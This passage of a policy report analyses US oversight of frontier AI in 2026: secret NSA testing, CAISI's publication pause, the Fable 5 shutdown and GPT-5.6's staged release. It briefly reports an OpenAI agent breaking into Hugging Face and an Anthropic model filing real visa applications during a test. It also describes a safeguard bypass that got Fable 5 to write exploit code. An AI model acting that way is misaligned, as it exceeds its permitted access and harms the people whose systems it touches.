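An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the government's review. In May, Trump called off a signing ceremony hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Safety testing did conflict with competitive advantage in this case, and competitive advantage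 took priority. But the pressure came from the president and an adviser close to the industry, and nothing suggests that the NSA asked for less time.

### The framework that the White House kept to itself

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The order makes the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, so outsiders had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

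The next day officials went through the final version with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. The companies' representatives could not photograph or scan the document and later had to rely on memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

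Outsiders know about its contents mainly from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly explaining either phrase. One participant summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". This vagueness is odd because the order calls for a threshold on a benchmark.

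The framework leaves out open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were thinking of adding them. This is a large gap because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

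People who usually disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said a "de facto licensing regime" was forming. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

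### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company has trained a closed model called Heron. It plans to let a few banks and power companies use Heron from October 1 and to sell it to everyone from November 1.

In August the company asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The NSA runs its benchmark, whose contents are secret but might include breaking into a copy of a corporate network. Heron scores above the threshold and the director designates it. The company learns of the designation but perhaps not the score, and staff without security clearances may never see the details.

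The company can stop cooperating at this point, but Heron remains a covered model. If the company continues, the government can have Heron from September 1. Officials have asked for versions as close as possible to the one that will go on sale. They keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who opens it, and let people from several agencies join the review. Meanwhile, the company and the government agree on which banks and power companies will get it first.

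On September 28 the testers discover that Heron can shut down a hospital's network. The order gives them no power to delay the release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order also has no procedure for a review that runs out of time or ends in disagreement. The company could still release Heron on October 1, but it would know that the government had other ways to make trouble for it.

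If Heron could instead guide someone through making a virus but was poor at hacking, the benchmark would miss it, although the framework's vaguer definition might cover it. If the company planned to publish Heron's weights, the framework would not apply.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the Commerce Department's centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which linked the instruction to fears that people would misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group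 work that the centre was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the centre be allowed to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". Even his case for openness was partly about competition with China. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

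The centre was publishing again within six weeks, but its reports were about Chinese models. Its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out on July 17, according to NIST (2026), and the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. A report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came later. The centre's list of publications at NIST includes no assessment since June devoted to an American model.

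These reports use American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names them, but the Kimi K3 report is less specific. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts at writing an attack, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. The report on NIST's page doesn't name those models.

So the centre treats American and Chinese models differently in public. This difference predates the June instruction, since the individual models that the centre had publicly assessed after its 2025 renaming were Chinese. The pause may therefore have stopped very few reports on American models, but it ruled out any new ones just when American models had become the most dangerous ones to test.

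The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about press reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship. The Trump administration had itself told the centre to study both in its AI Action Plan. Khanna (2026) gave the secretary until September 1 to explain the reported change and the block on publication.

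### What the NSA has done with its new role

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This makes it hard to tell how much access the order brought. The NSA had already been testing Mythos before the order.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in December, gives the most revealing account. It reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether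 all of them did. The NSA then rushed out a public warning and instructions for replacing vulnerable encryption.

interstice (2026), who shared the article on the forum LessWrong, picked out its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is right, the agency has more influence over releases than the order gives it. Section 3(c) rules out a compulsory licence, but a company that gives way to a private request from an intelligence agency has not applied for one. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

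This is also some of the best evidence against the subordination objection, since a security agency wanted American companies to slow down. Rivalry was still one motive, because officials feared that China would steal the work. The NSA also breaks codes, so it would have its own reasons for keeping such a discovery quiet. Only people inside the process can judge how much each motive mattered, and the account relies on one journalist's reporting.

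The voluntary arrangement did at least get the companies to share a dangerous finding months before the public heard of it. They shared it with a civilian testing office as well as the NSA, so the episode doesn't show that they would have shared it only with a spy agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the vice-president and the defence and Treasury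 secretaries are also members.

An intelligence chief leads this mixed body. Trump announced that its job was to keep America in the lead as well as to protect the public.

The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out what the government should do about AI. By mid-October it had produced a warning and a plan for a report, but no rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

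The warning to AI companies was that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. It followed the disclosure that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications on a real website during a test. Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system for civilian companies to give the government early notice of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

Such a system would fill a gap in the August framework. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congress had not passed a law on the subject either. Under Michael's system, the government would learn what went wrong, but hospitals and researchers would benefit only if officials passed the information on.

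The president's science advisers will write the report on AI risk. It is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic puts loss of control on the agenda of a body led by an intelligence chief, four months after an order that dealt only with hacking.

### Which objections to the secrecy survive

There is a good case for keeping a hacking benchmark secret. If the NSA tested each model by having it exploit twenty unrepaired flaws in widely used software, publishing the test would give criminals a list of targets. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. It also stops developers from tuning their models to the test. And if the government announced that a particular unreleased model was the best in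 the world at hacking, spies would know which one to steal.

These reasons apply to test questions, unrepaired flaws and perhaps the scores of unreleased models. They don't explain why companies that want to take part can't read an unclassified framework, or why the public can't know how many models the NSA has designated. They are also weak reasons for secrecy about a model already on sale. The British institute publishes scores for named American models, and developers describe their models' hacking ability in their own system cards.

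Hickok's complaint about reporting therefore still applies, but more narrowly. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to Congress's auditors, and provides no way to contest a designation, which leaves a small developer with nobody to appeal to. Congress's intelligence committees can still question the NSA in private, but members of Congress can't cite in public what they hear there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

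Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal computers would become an attractive target if they held sensitive details of several companies' best models. The framework's access logs and secure storage reduce this risk, but outsiders can't check how well they work.

The objection that the order's text covers only cyber risk is correct. This limit matters most for loss of control, because a hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when asked. The agent that broke into Hugging Face raised a different question, whether a model will attack a system without being told to. The October task force may broaden the government's focus, but so far it has only commissioned a report. Biological and chemical testing remains with other agencies, including a Commerce Department centre that now says little publicly about American models.

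CISA's weakness is the hardest objection to answer. The Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office, and the latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025.

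Putting the NSA in charge of the benchmark didn't cause these cuts. But testing protects people only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds, and the order gives much of that work to CISA. If a covered model finds a flaw in the software that runs a rural hospital, the NSA can keep the discovery secret for a while, but the hospital still needs someone to help it install the fix.

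## Compulsion: the 2023 reporting rule and the 2026 limits on model releases

Executive Order 14409 lets developers refuse to give the government early access to their models, but other security laws give the president power over companies. Since 2023 the government has used two of these laws to demand safety reports from AI developers and to cut off access to two models. In June 2026 it also got OpenAI to hold back a release simply by asking.

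The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran the safety reporting and administers the export controls on sensitive technology. It also surveys the industries that supply the armed forces. BIS is a civil office in the Commerce Department with a security mandate, so the government could use these powers without putting a defence or intelligence agency in charge.

### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

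Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could direct industry to supply the armed forces. The act also lets the president demand information from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. President Biden relied on it in section 4.2 of his October 2023 order on AI (Federal Register, 2023).

The 2023 rule required companies to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach the main threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training would take longer, because no cluster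 runs at its theoretical maximum throughout.

Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the models' weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests. Until official testing guidance existed, this included any tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

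Self-replication is part of the loss-of-control problem. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS's proposal for permanent rules, also addresses that problem. The models it covers include those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The proposal, which relied on a law about military supplies, therefore covered more of the problem than Executive Order 14409 does, since the NSA's benchmark measures only hacking.

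BIS sent a compulsory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) listed the survey among the steps agencies had completed. The September proposal would have required companies to report every quarter. In April, for example, a company would have told BIS about any large training run it planned to conduct before mid-October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

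Reporting would have required very little work from the industry. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all of them combined. If there were 15, each would have spent an average of about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

It is much harder to say what risk the reports reduced. The law keeps them confidential, and officials don't appear to have named any danger the reports uncovered. The order gave the government no power to stop a release if a report was alarming. BIS also estimated in 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the main threshold, so the reports would have been most useful for later models.

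Because the Defense Production Act exists to support the national defence, BIS had to justify the reports by explaining why safety tests mattered to military suppliers. It argued that weapons makers would need reliable AI that an enemy could not sabotage. It also wanted to know whether "action is necessary to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". The government could therefore have used the same reports to make AI safer or to get more of it for the armed forces. This possibility fits the subordination objection, but nobody outside the government knows how officials used the answers.

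Critics disagreed about whether the reporting duty went too far or not far enough. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that Biden had used a Cold War defence law to impose it, although broader worries such as discrimination and lost jobs had driven the order. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wanted companies to submit raw test data and to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it.

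The proposal did have published reasons and numerical standards, and anyone could comment on it for a month, but it set out no procedure for appealing a demand. Its greatest weakness was that it depended on an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements. The EPA's powers over CFCs were harder to remove because they came from Congress.

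### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Seventeen months later, the administration that had dropped compulsory reporting used a far stronger power. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

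| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic turns both models off |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws all the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

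Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the restrictions in a letter to Anthropic. The company would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the limits were necessary.

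The letter required Anthropic to cut off foreigners but not Americans. It took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A customer in Ohio might be a citizen or on a work visa, and an email address and a credit card don't show which. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the only safe way to obey was to shut out everyone.

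### Whether using a model counts as an export

BIS usually sets export controls through public rules. It can also privately inform one company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

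Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on two provisions:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- A BIS regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

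The regulation was an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence pointed to a risk from foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities, but it found no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide ban.

It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely is an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on American servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

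The government had two possible replies. Access might amount to handing over the technology, because foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. A model's answers might also count as controlled information if they would help someone make a cyberweapon.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the comparison between giving someone access to the model and handing it over. The rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a programmer could, with enough effort, figure out how it works. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer from them as dangerous.

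Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more favourable to the government and thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for the restrictions (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). But he wrote a day before the letter became public, so he had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. The later analyses, which could quote the letter, make the government's legal position look weaker.

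Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. The government feared that people would use Fable 5 for hacking, but the letter left American criminals free to use the model. It protected the public from them only because Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones. Export law is even less useful against loss of control, since a licence controls who may use a model and not how the model behaves.

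### How serious the bypass was

The restrictions followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

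David Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the most detailed defence of the decision. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives some support to the claim about the request, citing a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

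Anthropic tested the claim about the weapon by giving the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same demonstration code. If this is right, the bypass gave hackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The result is also narrow, because it concerns only the flaws in Amazon's report. A bypass that releases harmless abilities might, with more work, release dangerous ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public. If people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, they would have something close to Mythos 5.

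The disagreement is therefore about how much the bypass could unlock. Anthropic called it narrow because it unlocked only one behaviour. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying. The government has published nothing to show that Amazon's method was broader than Anthropic claimed.

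Amazon is hard to dismiss as a source because it has invested heavily in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. But its researchers may have found a real weakness that was too small to justify a recall. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argued that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI for harmful tasks, and that other leading models were probably only months behind. If any bypass were grounds for withdrawal, no capable model could stay on the market.

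Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted it and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's earlier report that the centre had little influence on the restrictions.

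### What the shutdown achieved and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the classifier may have done little to reduce the danger Amazon reported. It would be more valuable if someone could have developed the method into a way to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

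Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the Commerce Department, because it means the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when it restricted the model. But CAISI had been told not to publish its findings on AI models, so the public has only Anthropic's word for this.

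Anthropic's promises were probably a bigger gain for the government. Officials will get expanded early access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic also promised to tell officials about serious bypasses of those safeguards, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

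This is good evidence that a power to compel can produce access. But Anthropic had already been sharing models with the government for almost two years, so the shutdown increased access that had begun under voluntary agreements.

The limits also hindered people who were trying to improve security. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign employees could shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all. That is an overstatement if the new access leads to better tests, but the immediate benefit does look small.

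Foreign customers also learned that Washington could take away a product they relied on. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. If they succeed, American security agencies will have less influence over the models that Europeans use.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made it harder to believe that safety was the government's only motive for the restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated them, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar hacking ability. However, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the restrictions by describing its models as weapons.

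The government could have answered the suspicion by publishing its evidence and the standard it had applied. It had no public standard, and Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not formally reviewed the letter. The only apparent way to challenge the letter was in court. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, while the case was pending.

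The CFC phase-out was far more predictable, because public regulations gave DuPont the dates of future cuts. AI changes too quickly for a schedule like that, but the government could publish the tests that a model must pass. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and list them in an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the threshold.

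Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that rates bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things. A government would still need its own judgement, since the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

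### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science office, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved customers at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the government's first such request before a release. A source told Axios that officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

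OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview of the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two cheaper ones. It gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become a permanent practice.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the model was dangerous, but not extremely so. When OpenAI had it attack the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but could not complete one. This kept it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general release.

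In July the administration dropped its objections after CAISI did more tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer the testers' questions. The delay had a real safety benefit because it gave the testers and the company more time to find weaknesses before criminals could use the model. The government did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra time prevented any harm.

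The request did much less harm than the letter to Anthropic. Nobody lost access to a product they were already using, and OpenAI had hoped from the start to release the model within a few weeks. But approved customers got a head start over their competitors, and officials never published how they chose those customers. A small security company left off the list could not find out why or ask anyone to reconsider.

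The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the government was worried about hacking ability in general and not only about Anthropic. It doesn't rule out hostility to Anthropic, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order. OpenAI had also been discussing its release with officials since before the June 12 letter.

A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That accurately describes Executive Order 14409. But customers had needed the government's approval to use the model, and Lutnick had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime.

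OpenAI also had good reason to think refusing would be risky, because Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A company thinking of refusing a voluntary test therefore has to weigh the possibility of another letter, without knowing what would trigger one.

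## The Pentagon's AI office

The NSA and the Commerce Department's centre mostly test AI models that other people will use, whereas the Pentagon buys AI for its own troops. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has to spread AI through the armed forces and also make sure the technology is safe to use. How the office has divided its money and attention between these two jobs is better evidence on the subordination objection than a mission statement.

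### Authority and staff

In 2018 the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, replaced it with the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to her. The office was to write policy on data and AI, remove obstacles to their use and build shared software. In August 2025 Hicks' successor, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion".

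Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the 2018 centre, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. But in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, credited the new structure with letting the office "move much more quickly". Both were talking about how fast the forces would adopt AI, and neither mentioned safety.

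The office has also lost many of its experts. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* described an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical employees after Trump returned to the presidency. The CDAO abolished its technology directorate, which had more than $340 million in 2024, and its first technology chief went back to a university laboratory. An official said closing the directorate had little effect because the other directorates had their own technical staff. Even so, the well-funded defence office had as much trouble keeping specialists as the Commerce Department's centre did.

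### Budgets, and the share for assurance

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for fiscal year 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). That is almost 900 times what the Commerce Department's centre has. But $9.4 billion of the request was for aerial drones, which do not make AI safer.

The CDAO's own budget is harder to determine because the Pentagon spreads it over several budget lines, some of which are shared with other offices. The table uses *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research budget of the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Amounts are in millions of dollars, for fiscal years that start in October.

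| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the CDAO's name | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 (shared AI tools, data and computing) | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| JADC2 (linking the forces' data and command systems) | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |

The budget lines in the CDAO's name almost vanished in 2026, but the other two, JADC2 and Alpha-1, gained more than twice what those lines lost. The CDAO leads the JADC2 work, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, and is one of several partners in Alpha-1. Much of the growth is for Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and choosing targets. The Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion in 2027 to give more people access to it, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027 to Move Beyond 'Fragmented'*.

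No public figure shows the share that goes to testing and assurance. The closest is for a small budget line that funded the CDAO's Responsible AI division. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* puts that line at $12.4 million in 2023, $13.0 million in 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025. The final figure for 2025 was $8.9 million, about 2.6% of the money in the CDAO's name. The Pentagon requested nothing for the line in 2026, because it was moving the work elsewhere.

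The true share could be higher, because Alpha-1 also pays for testing tools and the budget doesn't list their cost separately. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* shows this spending on tools. Still, the only budget line an outsider could follow was small under Biden and disappeared under Trump.

### The generative-AI task force and the testing tools

In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to study generative AI, such as chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. Its job included recommending how to use these tools "in a responsible manner" (CDAO 2023). DefenseScoop reported that over a year the task force looked at hundreds of possible uses and sorted them into 15 areas, from battlefield decisions to health records.

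The task force found many promising uses, but CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) also lists concerns, including hallucinations (confident but false answers), security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, and "limited test and evaluation techniques". The task force advised commanders to use generative AI only where it suited the job, but its first recommendation was to keep running pilot projects quickly, with testers embedded in the teams. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and gave a new unit $100 million to speed up delivery, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

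The CDAO also produced tools for testers, including a Responsible AI Toolkit that takes project teams through the risks of particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, and templates for recording what data a model learned from and how well it works. In one red-teaming exercise whose results the Pentagon announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three language models on medical tasks and reported over 800 possible faults and biases.

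This is real safety work that a civil office would have had trouble doing, since few can get military doctors to spend time trying to make chatbots fail. But the toolkit is guidance, and its effect depends on whether commanders have time to follow it.

### GenAI.mil and Maven

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, in December 2025. It started with a version of Google's Gemini, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a month later that xAI's Grok would join it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that by May 2026 the site had more than 1.2 million users, who had access to over 60,000 AI agents. He also said that more than 30,000 people had received training, which is about one user in forty.

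Most of these people are probably drafting memos and looking up regulations, where a wrong answer does little harm. An error in Maven could do more. Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". The testimony includes figures for users, agents, targets and speed, but none for mistaken targets or for what the office spent on checking the software.

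### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth set out the policy behind this growth in a memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders (Department of War, 2026). It committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force through seven fast projects, including GenAI.mil. In its best-known sentence, Hegseth told staff that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

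Outside AI research, "alignment" can mean getting everyone in an office to agree. Hegseth did not define the word, and the sentence comes in a passage about the pace of work, so he may have meant that staff should not wait for every department to sign off. If he meant the technical sense, he was telling the military to field AI systems that might not behave as intended. Either way, he set no limits, such as an exception for weapons.

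Hegseth also ordered officials to remove "blockers" and listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the places to look for them. This could mean that testing is a blocker or that blockers slow testing down. The first reading is more likely, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". In a speech three days later, Hegseth put testing among the barriers that "we are blowing up", as Lopez reported for the department in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

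A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. This includes much of the Pentagon's guidance on AI safety, which is its own policy. One example is the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use.

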